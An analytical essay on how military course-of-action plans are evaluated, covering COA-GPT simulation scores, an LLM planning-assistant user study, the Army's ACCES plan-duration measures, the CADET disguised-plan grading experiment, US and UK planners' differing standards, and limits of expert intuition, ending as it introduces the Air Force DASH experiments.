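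The simulated units also follow orders more reliably than real ones. Each carries out its one command until the battle ends, and no order goes missing or arrives late. But this simplification can also hurt a plan. In a sample plan from the paper, mechanised infantry is to provide covering fire, but neither of the two commands tells one unit to cover another or to wait until it has crossed. The score therefore measures a much cruder plan than the one an officer would read. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT's higher losses may come from this lack of control, because the trained agents and the human expert could issue new commands throughout the battle.

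They may be right, but then we can learn little about planning from the comparison with the expert. The expert improvised with a mouse and keyboard, while COA-GPT had to commit at the start to one command for each unit. A fairer baseline, which the experiment lacks, would be plans written by officers under the same restriction and run in the same game.

### What repetition buys

Despite these faults, the method supplies the missing counterfactual, though only within the game. Another laboratory with the same map and commands can repeat the battles, and a critic who dislikes the formula can apply a different one to the same losses.

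Rerunning a plan also lets researchers isolate the effect of an amendment. In Halpin's division exercise, nobody could tell how much each fragmentary order had helped to hold the flank. With COA-GPT, a researcher can run a plan, send the aircraft against a different target and run it again. The difference in score shows the effect of that change, at least against this enemy.

Researchers could use the same freedom to test the weak points by hiding some of the enemy's positions from the model, writing several scripts for the defenders, letting orders arrive late and trying a range of weights. There would be much more reason to consider a plan better if it beat its rival under nearly all of these conditions than if it won a single scenario by 3%. But every variation would still use the same rules for who hits whom.

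### Later systems

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) cites the COA-GPT scores as evidence that GPT-4 writes high-quality courses of action, and gives this as one reason for building its assistant on OpenAI's models. Most of the team works for CAE, a simulation company, and one member is from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory.

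They replaced the game with GESI, CAE's own simulation platform, and the river crossing with the protection of a sensitive site. The player directs a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed response unit and an emergency vehicle. One language model writes an overall plan at the start. As events occur, a second suggests the next step within about ten seconds, and a third answers the player's questions. The advice can therefore change during the operation, unlike COA-GPT's commands in the 2024 experiment.

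The larger change was that Price and colleagues measured whether people did better with the AI than without it, a comparison that is missing for Maven. Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, each played four ten-minute sessions, with and without the assistant and with either five or fourteen threats. The assistant's suggestions were credible, but the players did not resolve threats measurably better or faster with it. They didn't use the assistant much, and it distracted them, especially when many threats arrived together. It also sometimes invented information or failed to follow rules in its prompt.

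With ten people, a simple paired comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about as large as the standard deviation of the differences between sessions, so the study may have missed a smaller benefit from the assistant. Experienced officers might also have used it differently. GESI is a professional tool, but the opponent was no more adaptive than TigerClaw's. Threats appeared at set times, and the system marked each one as resolved when the right units reached it. Because the designers had built in the correct responses, success was easy to measure, but the test left out most of what makes a plan hard to judge.

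Other researchers have used language models to interpret simulated battles. In *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, Zhang and Li (2025) had models write reports on battles between a red and a blue side, with five settings and ten trials of each. Some of the reports recommend changes to the forces. Three people and three AI products graded the reports by a formula in which accuracy counts for 30% and attractive layout for 20%. The grades show which reports readers preferred. Zhang and Li could have tested the recommendations by running the simulation again with the suggested changes, but they report no such test.

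The US Army has meanwhile tested COA-GPT with soldiers outside the game. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes its use in a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, where leaders could direct the AI by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory now calls COA-GPT a testbed and refines it using soldiers' feedback. It says the system could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but its announcement gives no scores for the plans. Researchers can also swap the system's components, so the 2024 results, which were obtained with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4-Vision, may be weak evidence about the version the soldiers used.

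## The US Army's measure of how long a plan lasts

COA-GPT's score depended on what happened to simulated units. Years earlier, the US armed forces had tried measuring only how long a plan stays in force before somebody has to change it, regardless of casualties or captured ground. If a staff writes a plan for a whole day and has to replace it by noon, the plan presumably had something wrong with it. Observers can time this without a model answer or a second battle for comparison.

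### From HEAT to ACCES

The idea came out of preparations for nuclear war. Two Pentagon agencies wanted to know how small a theatre headquarters could be and still do its job, because a smaller one would be more likely to survive a nuclear attack. They first needed a way to tell an effective headquarters from an ineffective one, so a contractor, Defense Systems, Inc., built the Headquarters Effectiveness Assessment Tool (HEAT). *A Headquarters Effectiveness Assessment Tool (HEAT) Evaluation of Headquarters Military Airlift Command* (Buettner, 1985) explains the method and applies it to the headquarters that ran American military air transport.

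HEAT treats a headquarters as an adaptive control system, which works roughly like a thermostat. The staff monitors and interprets the situation, thinks of possible actions, predicts their results, chooses an action and issues orders, then begins again. It does this to keep measures such as casualties and lost territory within expected limits. On this view, a plan that lasts is a sign that the staff has the situation under control.

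The tool contains 141 measures, but Buettner regards only two as true measures of effectiveness. One is the percentage of a plan's intended period during which it is not in force. The other rates each cycle of control as excellent, adequate or inadequate. Most of the rest are for diagnosing particular steps, and none directly measures the quality of the decision. For instance, when a staff compares options, observers record the number and variety of the options but not their quality.

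Buettner rejects combat results as a measure because a force can win even if its headquarters planned badly. Yet he also writes that no headquarters can count as effective if its mission failed. Both statements can be true if success is necessary but not sufficient for effectiveness. An evaluator would then still have to wait for the result of the fighting, which depends partly on luck.

From 1986 the Army Research Institute had the same contractor adapt HEAT for division staffs. The result was ACCES, the system that Halpin describes. The institute and two later contractors kept revising it until 1993. Its premise, as Halpin states it, is that a good plan stays in force for its whole intended life and needs no modification beyond the contingencies built into it. A contingency is a change that the staff has prepared in advance, such as a second crossing site in case the enemy destroys the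 first bridge. Plans that fall short of this ideal rank as follows, from best to worst:

1. The plan needs minor adjustments, but its basic idea stays the same.
2. The staff has to carry out a contingency that differs significantly from the intended course of action.
3. The staff has to cancel the plan and issue a new one.

### Duration, stability and success

*Plan duration* is the time from the moment a plan takes effect until the staff completes it or makes a substantive change, not covered by the contingencies, to one of its four elements (mission, task organization, boundaries or schedule). *Plan stability* is that time as a share of the time the plan was meant to last. If a staff writes a plan for 24 hours and changes it after 9, its stability is

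$$\frac{9}{24} = 37.5\%.$$

HEAT's version of the measure counts the other part of the period, so the same plan would score 62.5%, and a lower score would be better.

To score several plans together, the analysts divided the total hours in force by the total hours intended. This gives longer plans more weight. Suppose the same staff also writes a 72-hour plan that lasts the full 72 hours. The pooled stability is 81 out of 96 hours, or 84%, while the average of the two plans' scores is 69%.

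*Planning success* is the percentage of plans that succeed, regardless of how long they last. A plan succeeds if the staff completes it without change (a "dominant" plan in ACCES) or with only the changes that its contingencies allow (an "adaptive" plan in ACCES). A fourth measure is the percentage of a plan's individual elements that survive, so a plan that keeps its mission and boundaries but loses its schedule and task organization scores 50%.

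### How observers collected the figures

The data came from command post exercises, in which real headquarters staffs direct simulated troops for about five days. People also directed the enemy, whereas COA-GPT's opponent was scripted. Applying ACCES in full required 16 to 20 observers. Each stood at a fixed post for about twelve and a half hours a day and wrote down every relevant exchange of information. They also copied the unit positions shown on the staff's maps, while another observer at the simulation centre recorded the units' actual positions in the simulation.

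Afterwards the observers spent two days combining their notes. Two or three experienced analysts then traced each recorded decision back to what the staff had known and forward to the orders that followed, and judged whether it changed the plan or merely activated a contingency. The clock times were objective, but this judgement determined when a plan ended, and Halpin gives no figure for how often two analysts agreed on it.

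Observers had orders not to disrupt the training, so they never asked officers to explain their actions. *ACCES Assessment of Command and Control During a Division-Level CPX, Late Spring* (Castro, Collingwood and colleagues, 1992) reports that only two of the 14 observers had done the job before. The log sheets therefore covered only part of what the staff did.

### What the exercises found

Plans did not last long. Halpin gives the results of three exercises from 1991 and a combined figure for nine.

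| Exercise | Plans scored | Median life of a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Late spring 1991 | 13 | 12.0 hours |
| Summer 1991, first exercise | 9 | 4.2 hours |
| Summer 1991, second exercise | 20 | 4.5 hours |
| Nine division exercises together | 106 | 4.9 hours |

Across the nine exercises, plans from the first day had a median life of 13.4 hours. The median fell to 4.0 hours on the second day, then rose slightly, to 4.5, 5.1 and 5.3 hours. The late-spring exercise suggests that plans became shorter-lived because the division had met the enemy. That happened about 16 hours after the start. The division's first-day plans lasted a median of 14 hours, while those from the next two days, when it was fighting, lasted 3.5 and 3.0 hours.

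The enemy was only one of the causes. *ACCES Assessment of Command and Control During a Division-Level CPX, Summer 1991* (Castro, Hicks and colleagues, 1992) describes the first summer exercise, in which one plan lasted 0.8 hours because traffic had jammed the main supply routes. In the second, the division had to regroup its units 12 times after unexpectedly strong enemy reactions. Halpin also reports that planners in the second exercise whose plans kept failing hurried to publish new ones with whatever information they had, and that some of the new plans failed partly as a result.

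Writing a plan often took longer than the plan lasted. In the first summer exercise, the staff took a median of 5.8 hours to issue an order after noticing that a change was necessary, and the plans then lasted 4.2 hours. Only eight orders had records good enough to time, so the comparison is rough, but it helps explain why so many plans were out of date soon after they took effect.

Stability was poor too. In the late-spring exercise, plans stayed in force for 112.9 of the 288 hours the staff had intended, or 39%. In the first summer exercise, they lasted 14.6 of 140 hours, or 10%. No plan in either exercise counted as successful. Castro and colleagues partly blame a lack of contingencies. The summer plans had none, and the only ones in the late-spring plans were for a battle that never developed.

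In the summary of their summer report, Castro and colleagues write that only 10% of the plans survived for their intended time, but in the body they write that none did. The 10% is the share of their intended hours that the plans lasted, not the chance that a plan survives.

They also depend heavily on how a single plan is counted. Another plan in the summer exercise had been in force for 27.3 hours when the exercise stopped. The analysts left it out because they could not know how long it would have lasted. Statisticians call such a case *censored*. Dropping censored cases makes lifetimes look shorter than they are, because the plans that last longest are the most likely to still be running at the end. If the staff had meant that plan to last exactly 27.3 hours and the analysts had included it, stability would have risen from 10% to 25%.

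An evaluator could use the same log sheets to rank either division's staff as the better planners, depending on the measure. The late-spring division's plans lasted longer and were more stable, but a smaller share of their elements survived (58%, against 61% for the summer division).

### What Halpin would not score

Writing about the division that drives north, Halpin acknowledged that "neither ACCES nor any other known methodology can evaluate" the commander's basic concept, because nobody could say what the concept's success was worth or how a different one would have gone.

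The admission matters especially because Halpin had better evidence than most people who judge plans. He headed the institute's research unit at Fort Leavenworth. His observers could sit inside the headquarters while officers made decisions, and the simulation recorded what was happening on both sides. ACCES had 56 main measures and 107 subordinate ones, but none could show whether the division should have driven north or dug in and waited.

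Analysts using ACCES could check factual reports against the simulation's "Ground Truth". In the late-spring exercise they checked 28 facts about friendly units, not counting locations, and all were correct, but none of the 13 plans succeeded. The staff knew a good deal about its own troops but sometimes underestimated the enemy, and it could not tell from a record of current positions how hard the enemy would fight the next day.

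Halpin chose to examine the planning process and its products "objectively" instead of making subjective judgements about a commander's decisions. Plan duration fits this approach, but people are tempted to infer a plan's quality from it. Halpin writes that stable plans are "presumably" the result of accurate and insightful analysis. The link between duration and quality depends on that presumption, and a plan can last for several other reasons.

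### Plans that last for the wrong reasons

A vague plan can last longer than a specific one because fewer events can make it fail. An order to "defend in sector and be ready for further tasks" could remain workable after almost anything the enemy did, while an order that depends on using a particular bridge at a set hour fails if the bridge is down. ACCES partly guards against rewarding vagueness because it also measures how many orders need clarification and whether orders match the commander's decision, but an order can meet the standard of clarity and still require very little.

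The stability measure has a related weakness, because the staff sets the intended life. The plan that lasted 9 hours scores 37.5% if the staff meant it for 24 hours but 90% if the staff meant it for 10. Analysts couldn't calculate stability for four of the nine plans in the summer exercise because the orders gave no end time. A staff that knew the scoring rules could improve its results by stating a shorter intended life, though nothing suggests that any of these staffs did.

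HEAT's main measure also rewards staffs for keeping a failing plan. Suppose two divisions begin the same 24-hour attack, and it is failing. One staff notices after 6 hours and replaces the plan, which gives it a stability of 25%. The other continues for the full 24 hours and scores 100%. Buettner's answer, in principle, was that an effective headquarters recognises when a plan is not working and replaces it in time. HEAT could also detect some of these cases by comparing the staff's picture of the battle with the real one, but its main measure would still give the first staff a lower score for doing what Buettner recommends.

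ACCES measures how fast a staff reacts, which helps a little. Halpin gives times for 125 orders from nine division exercises. Staffs issued 34 of them as soon as they recognised the need and took a median of 2.3 hours to issue the rest. But ACCES starts timing only when somebody recognises the need, so a staff that takes ten hours to notice a disaster and ten minutes to respond is recorded as taking ten minutes, and a staff that never notices is not timed at all.

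Any plan looks good if the enemy does nothing. The first-day plans, for example, lasted longest partly because there was hardly anyone to disturb them. Halpin's remedy was to compare a unit's results with those of other units in similar exercises, instead of setting a fixed standard for a good score. ACCES also recorded details of each scenario to make these comparisons fairer. But the institute kept revising the measures and the observers' training, which Halpin acknowledges made it difficult to build a stable baseline.

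The people running an exercise can also shorten a plan's life. In the summer exercise, the director decided that the division had practised attacking enough and steered events to put it back on the defensive. Castro and colleagues think this may have contributed to the division's apparent trouble carrying out its plans, though they found no specific example in their data.

Finally, a good staff may abandon a plan because things are going better than expected. In Halpin's own scenario, one of the first amendments adjusts the schedule after unexpected early success. Under a strict reading of the rules, that amendment ends the plan's life just as a defeat would. The plan would have survived if the staff had foreseen the opportunity and written a contingency for it. It is reasonable to reward that foresight, but no staff can write a contingency for every piece of luck.

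ACCES has two measures that might separate good changes from bad ones. One is the share of orders in which the staff keeps the initiative instead of reacting to the enemy. That share was 81% in the late-spring exercise, even though every plan failed. An order counts if it assumes that friendly forces will dominate, so an overconfident staff can score well. Castro and colleagues suspected that excessive optimism was one reason why the summer staff prepared no contingencies.

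The other is the percentage of plan changes that were not due to failures in the headquarters. This comes closest to what an evaluator wants, because a change made to exploit a success would not count against the staff. But to decide that faulty staff work caused a change, an analyst has to judge whether the plan would have survived with better staff work. Sometimes that is easy, for example when the staff orders a brigade over a bridge that an unread report had listed as destroyed. In harder cases, the analyst faces the same counterfactual question that stopped Halpin from evaluating the commander's concept.

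### Do stable plans win?

The measure would be more convincing if stable plans led to success more often than unstable ones, but Halpin reports no such comparison. In *Review of Command and Control Models and Theory*, Crumley and Sherman (1990) had already called for models that explain how the work of a headquarters affects the outcome of a battle. After reviewing 66 documents for the same institute, they concluded that no existing model was developed enough, or had enough data behind it, for prediction or analysis.

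Nine exercises would have been too few to establish whether plan stability is related to success. With one stability score and one measure of success from each, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A strong correlation would also be hard to interpret, because a powerful enemy both disrupts plans and wins battles. Stability would therefore be correlated with victory even if it contributed nothing to it.

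Halpin saw a more modest use for ACCES: comparing a new command system with the one it replaced. Someone could test an AI planning tool this way by giving similar staffs the same exercise with and without it. Plan duration might still be a misleading measure in that test. A staff that needs six hours to write an order will put up with a mediocre plan, but a staff that can get a new draft in minutes has less reason to and will probably change plans more often. If each change is an improvement, the staff is better off with the tool even though its plans don't last as long.

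### What became of ACCES

The institute finished its planned work on ACCES at the end of 1993. A reduced version was used in the 1994 exercise Prairie Warrior. In April 1994, an Army colonel asked for ACCES to help evaluate the Army's new family of command computers, but there was too little money and time that year. *The Army Command and Control Evaluation System Documentation* (Ross, Layton and Hayes, 1995) notes that evaluators had rarely used ACCES outside division exercises.

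ACCES was hard to sustain. Commanders in training want to know what went wrong while everyone still remembers it, but most ACCES figures were not ready until several days after the exercise. Small departures from the usual format could also ruin the data. The organisers of one test of an intelligence system changed their arrangements several times in the last weeks, and the ACCES team collected nothing useful.

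Later researchers still studied how staffs work but looked for quicker methods. In *Measurement of Command/Control Staff Performance in Tactical Training Environments*, McCluskey, Fowlkes and colleagues present TRACE, a more streamlined tool for collecting detailed measures of staff processes. Published uses of ACCES itself seem to stop in the mid-1990s. The five criteria for a valid course of action in current joint doctrine do not include plan duration, although a staff still has to consider how long its fuel and ammunition will last if its plan is to be feasible.

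## Officers grading disguised plans in the CADET experiment

Halpin's observers timed plans to avoid having to give opinions of them. An evaluator can instead ask experienced officers what they think of a plan. Officers can weigh qualities that timing doesn't measure, but they may favour plans that look familiar, or distrust a plan because a computer wrote it. In the early 2000s, the developers of a planning tool for the US Army tried to remove the prejudice against computers by disguising the plans before officers graded them.

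### A planner built from rules

The Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET) relies on rules about military tasks. Its developers drew up these rules with the help of experienced officers. Work on CADET began in 1996, and it contains no language model. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes both the software and the experiment.

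A staff gives CADET a course of action as a sketch and a short written statement. Together they contain between 2 and 20 high-level tasks, such as an attack along a named route to destroy an enemy battalion. CADET turns these into up to 500 detailed actions, with the unit, time, route, supplies and expected losses for each. This took about 20 seconds on a laptop of the period. The result is a *synchronization matrix*, a table showing what each unit does in each period of the operation, which staffs normally fill in by hand.

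CADET picks the tasks that are most important or have the least room in the timetable, and its rules break them down into 10 to 20 smaller ones. It assigns these to units and time slots, finds routes, and estimates fuel, ammunition and casualties. Then it starts on the next batch.

The rules also add enemy actions to the plan. For example, when one brigade passes through another's lines, both are exposed to artillery. If the enemy has guns within range, CADET adds an enemy bombardment, then adds friendly tasks to find the guns and shell them. It adds no further replies, because the developers found that another round produced more detail without helping the user.

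CADET does not search for the best plan, and Kott and colleagues do not claim that its plans are optimal. If a task does not fit into the time available, CADET finishes the plan anyway and marks the problem. The developers had noticed that users often preferred to accept a risk or change the original concept.

People always choose the concept. In Halpin's exercise, the commander would have had to choose between driving north and digging in, and CADET would have worked out the details of either. The experiment therefore compared two ways of working out the same concept. It did not test the choice of concept, which Halpin had declined to score.

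### Twenty packages and nine judges

The team took five scenarios from Army exercises. All were brigade attacks, but they differed in terrain, forces and scheme of manoeuvre. For each, the team found the original sketch and the handwritten matrix that a human staff had made from it. In a few cases the written statement was missing, so the team reconstructed it from the sketch and the matrix. CADET's instructions in those cases came partly from the human staff's finished work, which may have made CADET's plan more like the staff's.

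The team then ran CADET on the same five courses of action, without adapting its rules to them. A retired Army officer reviewed the results and changed or deleted no more than 2–3% of the entries. In a matrix with 500 entries, that could mean 10 or 15 corrections, and even one could matter a great deal if it removed an impossible order. The grades therefore reflect the combined work of CADET and an experienced officer. The developers also expected people to use the tool this way.

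The team then prepared each of the ten plans in two styles without changing the content. It typed the human plans into a spreadsheet in their original wording, then made a second version with standard terms, uniform abbreviations and correct spelling. For CADET's plans, it made a second version with common spelling mistakes and inconsistent terminology. This produced 20 packages, each with a sketch, a statement, a matrix and a questionnaire.

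Nine officers from the Army and the Marines acted as judges. Most were colonels or lieutenant colonels on active duty, and two had recently retired. Each received four packages at random, never two from the same scenario, and did not know how anyone had produced them. The judges gave three grades to each package:

- correctness and feasibility, from 1 to 10
- completeness and thoroughness, from 1 to 10
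- a comparison with the products they saw in the Army at the time, from "much worse" to "much better"

The instructions tied a grade of 5 to the typical quality of current practice.

Kott and colleagues estimated that a human plan took about 16 person-hours and a CADET plan 0.4. Nobody had recorded how long the five staffs worked, so the 16 hours came from people who knew similar exercises and assumed four or five officers working for three or four hours. The 0.4 hours cover less than two minutes of computing and about 20 minutes of review. They exclude the time to enter the sketch and statement, which the team expected to arrive in digital form. Even if entering them took an hour, CADET would be more than ten times faster, so the claim that it is faster does not depend on the exact figures.

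### The grades

Across the five scenarios, the human plans averaged 4.4 and CADET's plans 4.2, with a standard deviation of about 2.0. Kott and colleagues call the difference statistically insignificant but do not name a test. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) reports that CADET won two scenarios, lost two and drew one.

Kott and colleagues also report that the undisguised human plans averaged 3.9 and the undisguised CADET plans averaged 4.4. If both styles counted equally, the averages for the disguised plans can be calculated.

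| Who made the plan | Human style | Machine style | Both styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 3.9 | about 4.9 | 4.4 |
| CADET and one officer | about 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Both kinds of plan scored below 5, the grade for typical practice, even though the human plans were examples of real practice. The judges may have remembered other staffs' work as better than it was, or these five staffs may have been weaker than most. With so few grades, the low scores could also be due to chance.

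Putting each plan in both styles lets an analyst separate the effect of content from that of appearance. Without the disguise, an officer who disliked computers could have recognised CADET's uniform abbreviations and marked the plan down, and an enthusiast could have marked it up. Kott and colleagues found no bias against plans that looked computerised. If anything, plans in the machine style scored about 0.7 points higher on average, while the difference between human and CADET content was 0.2 points.

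Undisguised CADET plans score half a point higher than undisguised human plans, but the two differ in appearance as well as content. When both are in machine style, the human plans lead by about half a point, and when both are in human style, they score almost the same. CADET's lead may therefore owe more to tidy presentation than to planning, although each average for a single style comes from only about nine gradings and chance could account for all of these gaps.

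Changing the spelling did not hide the fact that CADET's matrices were larger and more detailed than the human ones. Some judges strongly disliked the extra detail. Their comments suggest that they pictured staff officers wasting hours on it, when a computer had produced it in seconds. Hiding where the plans came from protected CADET from prejudice but also exposed it to a criticism that did not apply. The judges were not asked to guess who had made each plan, so nobody knows how well the disguise worked.

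### What "no difference" can mean

Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET saves a great deal of time "without loss of quality". That would follow if the experiment had been able to detect a loss. Nine judges with four packages each make at most 36 gradings, or about 18 for each kind of plan. Treating each grading as a single independent number, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

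$$2.0 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{18} + \frac{1}{18}} \approx 0.67.$$

The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 1.6 points worse for CADET to about 1.2 points better. For an experiment of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the difference must be at least about 1.9 points, nearly a full standard deviation. To detect a half-point difference just as reliably, the team would have needed about 250 gradings of each kind, or 125 judges.

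To show that two sets of plans are equally good, researchers usually decide in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. If the Army had been willing to ignore a difference of up to one point, the usual equivalence test would require the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within that margin. The interval runs from 1.3 points worse to 0.9 points better. CADET may well have been as good as the staffs, but these grades don't show it, even with this fairly generous margin.

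The real uncertainty is larger because the gradings are not independent. Each judge supplied four, and a harsh judge may by chance have received more plans of one kind. There were also only five human plans and five CADET plans. Another hundred judges would have shown more precisely what officers thought of these ten plans, but little about how CADET would do on another attack, a defence or a withdrawal.

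The officers also disagreed with one another. Kott and colleagues report wide scatter and sharply different comments on the same product, but they do not measure the agreement between judges, as MA-Bench later did for planners grading briefs written by AI. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two judges' grades for the same set of plans, the reliability of an average over $k$ judges is

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

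Reliability is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the plans and not from who graded them. If $\rho$, the reliability of a single judge's grade, were 0.2, each plan would need 16 judges for its average grade to reach a reliability of 0.8. In the CADET experiment, each package had fewer than two judges on average.

When judges are inconsistent, adding more of them makes a real difference between plans easier to detect, but it doesn't help if their grades are unrelated to whether a plan would work. In that case, human and computer plans would get the same average score however many officers took part, and so would good and bad plans. The team could have tested for this by including a few plans with serious faults, such as a battalion ordered to be in two places at once or an attack with no ammunition resupply. If the judges had graded those plans clearly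 lower and still graded CADET's plans level with the staffs', the result would have been much stronger evidence that CADET's plans were as good.

Working staffs used CADET in an earlier Army trial, which Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002) describe in *AI on the Battlefield*. Eight officers at Fort Leavenworth split into two groups of four. One group planned by hand while the other used a set of tools that included CADET, and the next day they swapped methods and worked on a similar scenario. The officers using the tools edited about 10–15% of the matrix entries, several times the share the retired officer changed. Both methods produced plans with roughly the same estimated duration and friendly losses. Rasch and colleagues say that two days with two groups were too few for statistical conclusions.

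The similar loss estimates are weaker evidence than they look. CADET's developers started with a formula for battle losses published by the military historian Trevor Dupuy. According to Ground and colleagues, it gave results that users did not expect, so the team changed the equations to match the experience of a panel of officers. Later agreement between CADET and officers about losses therefore resulted partly from this change, though the officers may have been right and the formula wrong.

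### Whose standard the judges apply

An officer who grades a plan compares it with their own idea of a good one, and these ideas differ even within one army. While adding drones to CADET, the developers consulted experts who predicted that commanders would use drones mainly to confirm what they already suspected. Ground and colleagues found that this view came largely from older officers, who were used to Army aircraft that bad weather often grounded. Younger officers used drones as a main source of intelligence and built their plans around them. Colonels might therefore have marked a plan down for the same reliance on drones that captains might have praised.

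Armies also differ in how they judge plans. For *What Is a Good Plan?* (2009), Rasmussen, Sieck and Smart interviewed 14 experienced campaign planners, six at Fort Leavenworth and eight at the British defence college at Cranfield. All were lieutenant colonels or equivalent, with 18 to 33 years of service. The interviews lasted one to two hours. To keep the answers concrete, the interviewers asked about particular plans the planners had worked on and what had made those plans good or bad.

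Four of the planners were stationed abroad, so the analysis used only the ten who were interviewed in their own country, five from each nation. The researchers extracted 210 statements about cause and effect in planning from the transcripts. One was "including too many contingencies leads to a plan with a rigid structure". They sorted the statements by topic and drew a map of each nation's ideas.

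The Americans wanted a plan to specify what each unit should do and how. Detail kept units synchronised and left fewer decisions for the people carrying out the plan. One planner called the idea that a plan is only a starting point "a cop-out for a staff that doesn't do detailed planning". He worried, for instance, that two units might distribute opposite propaganda messages in different parts of the same town.

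The British wanted a plan to explain how its actions would lead to its goal. Subordinates who understood the reasoning could change the actions when the situation changed and still serve the commander's purpose. Too much detail about the actions made this harder. One British planner showed an American general a map with dots marking where troops would stop people entering or leaving an area. The general thought two of the dots were too far apart and asked for exact grid references. The planner supplied them, though he would have left the troops to find the best spot when they got there.

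Part of the difference may come from how staffs work with their commanders. American planners typically saw the commander at a few formal briefings, while British planners could consult theirs throughout. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that an American staff may add more options because it is less sure what the commander wants.

The two groups also disagreed about contingencies. The Americans thought that including more of them made a plan safer because fewer events would come as a surprise. The British thought that each one added assumptions and made the plan more rigid, and so riskier.

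Both can be right in different circumstances. Suppose a plan rests on an assumption that holds 70% of the time, and a contingency would cover half of the remaining cases. Adding the contingency gives the staff a suitable plan 85% of the time instead of 70%, but the extra complexity may lead to mistakes. If units carry out the simple plan correctly 95% of the time and the more complex one 90% of the time, the contingency raises the chance of success from about 67% to 77%. If they carry out the complex plan correctly only 75% of the time, the contingency lowers it to about 64%. No planner in the study had such figures, and they would vary with the training of the troops.

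Ten interviews are a small basis for describing two armed forces. The Americans were all from the Army, while the group at Cranfield included airmen and a marine, so part of the contrast may be between services. Rasmussen, Sieck and Smart warn in *US/UK Mental Models of Planning*, their conference paper on the same interviews, that planners may have held ideas they did not mention. The CADET judges are also a reason for caution, because they were American officers reading highly detailed, synchronised matrices, and some of them hated the detail.

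Still, the views the planners expressed are enough to produce opposite grades for the same plan. For example, a brigade might have to seize a bridge by dawn so that a division can cross. One staff writes a matrix with 400 timed entries and six contingencies. Another writes two pages that explain why the division needs the bridge, give each battalion a task and a purpose, and let the battalion commanders choose their positions. The grades below are invented.

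| Plan | Judge who wants specified action | Judge who wants coherence and freedom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 entries, six contingencies | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Two pages of tasks and reasons | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |

A panel with equal numbers of each kind of judge would report no difference between the plans, although every member saw a difference of five points. A panel drawn from one side would report a large difference, and its judges might agree closely, but they would agree because they share an idea of what makes a good plan. None of the grades shows which plan is more likely to take the bridge. Rasmussen and colleagues did not ask their planners to grade each other's plans, but they expect British and American plans to look poor by each other's criteria.

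Measures that look objective can reflect the same preferences. The ACCES measure of planning success, for example, favoured plans with contingencies, which the American planners recommended and the British planners distrusted.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

Officers might still be good judges of plans if experience had taught them what works. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when experience does this in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement and Klein for studying skilled professionals such as firefighters, and they had expected to disagree. They concluded that an expert's intuition is trustworthy when the situation offers regular cues to what will happen next and the expert has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who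 pick individual stocks or predict politics years ahead do not, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because experts can feel just as sure when the conditions are not met.

War has regularities. Attackers who cross a minefield slowly under fire usually take heavy losses, and columns that share a narrow road cause traffic jams. But the opponent tries to break any pattern the planner relies on, and new weapons can make old cues misleading. The Ukrainian planners had seen Russian troops collapse at Kharkiv and took this as a sign of how other Russian troops would behave the following summer.

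Feedback is even scarcer. The American and British planners in the 2009 study agreed that nobody can know whether a plan is good until it has "made contact". Most plans never do, and when one does, its planners see a single result that also depends on luck, the enemy and later amendments. An officer who saw one plan carried out every month for 25 years would see 300 results, each from a different situation. Even under ideal conditions, it would take 346 results to tell a plan with a 60% chance of success from one with a 45% chance.

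The American planners judged the result by whether units had done the specified actions at the right time and in the right order, while the British planners judged it by whether the plan had helped people make good decisions as events changed. Each group could therefore find support for its existing view in the same operation.

Planners do learn quickly and clearly whether their superiors like a plan. One American told Rasmussen and colleagues that presentation was a huge part of every plan his team made, and that if the commander had to ask many questions, the team was probably failing to explain it well. Years of such briefings can teach an officer to predict very accurately what commanders will approve. An officer who later becomes a commander or a judge may apply the same standard to others, so a whole army can come to agree on what a good plan looks like without having tested whether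 such plans succeed.

People can draw the wrong lesson even from results. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He was infecting them by examining their tongues with unwashed hands. Similarly, a commander who distrusts a plan may give it fewer troops or abandon it early, then take its failure as proof of good judgement.

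Exercises give officers more practice than war does, and they provide good feedback on some parts of planning. Officers can see within hours whether a convoy arrived on time, a battalion ran short of fuel, or two units blocked each other at a crossing. They learn less about how a real enemy would respond, because umpires, simulations and the exercise director decide much of what happens.

Kahneman and Klein observed that professionals are often expert in some parts of their work and not in others. A colonel's judgment that a brigade cannot refuel and cross a river in two hours deserves more trust than the same colonel's prediction that the enemy will retreat, because the colonel has probably watched units try to do both tasks in that time. On the CADET questionnaire, judges gave a single grade for correctness and feasibility, so a judge who gave a plan 4 might have spotted an impossible timetable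 or disliked the way the staff chose to fight.

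## The US Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in which AI tools did small, urgent pieces of planning. Much of this work depends on whether an aircraft has the fuel, time and support for its task, which someone can check without fighting a battle. In the third experiment, the Air Force rated 97% of the best tool's options "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the military crews' options. This 49-point gap needs explaining, because the CADET judges had found almost no difference between computer and human plans.

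DASH stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The team behind the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), a programme to connect air and space forces, leads the experiments. The 805th Combat Training Squadron hosts them at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. The human planners are mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation.

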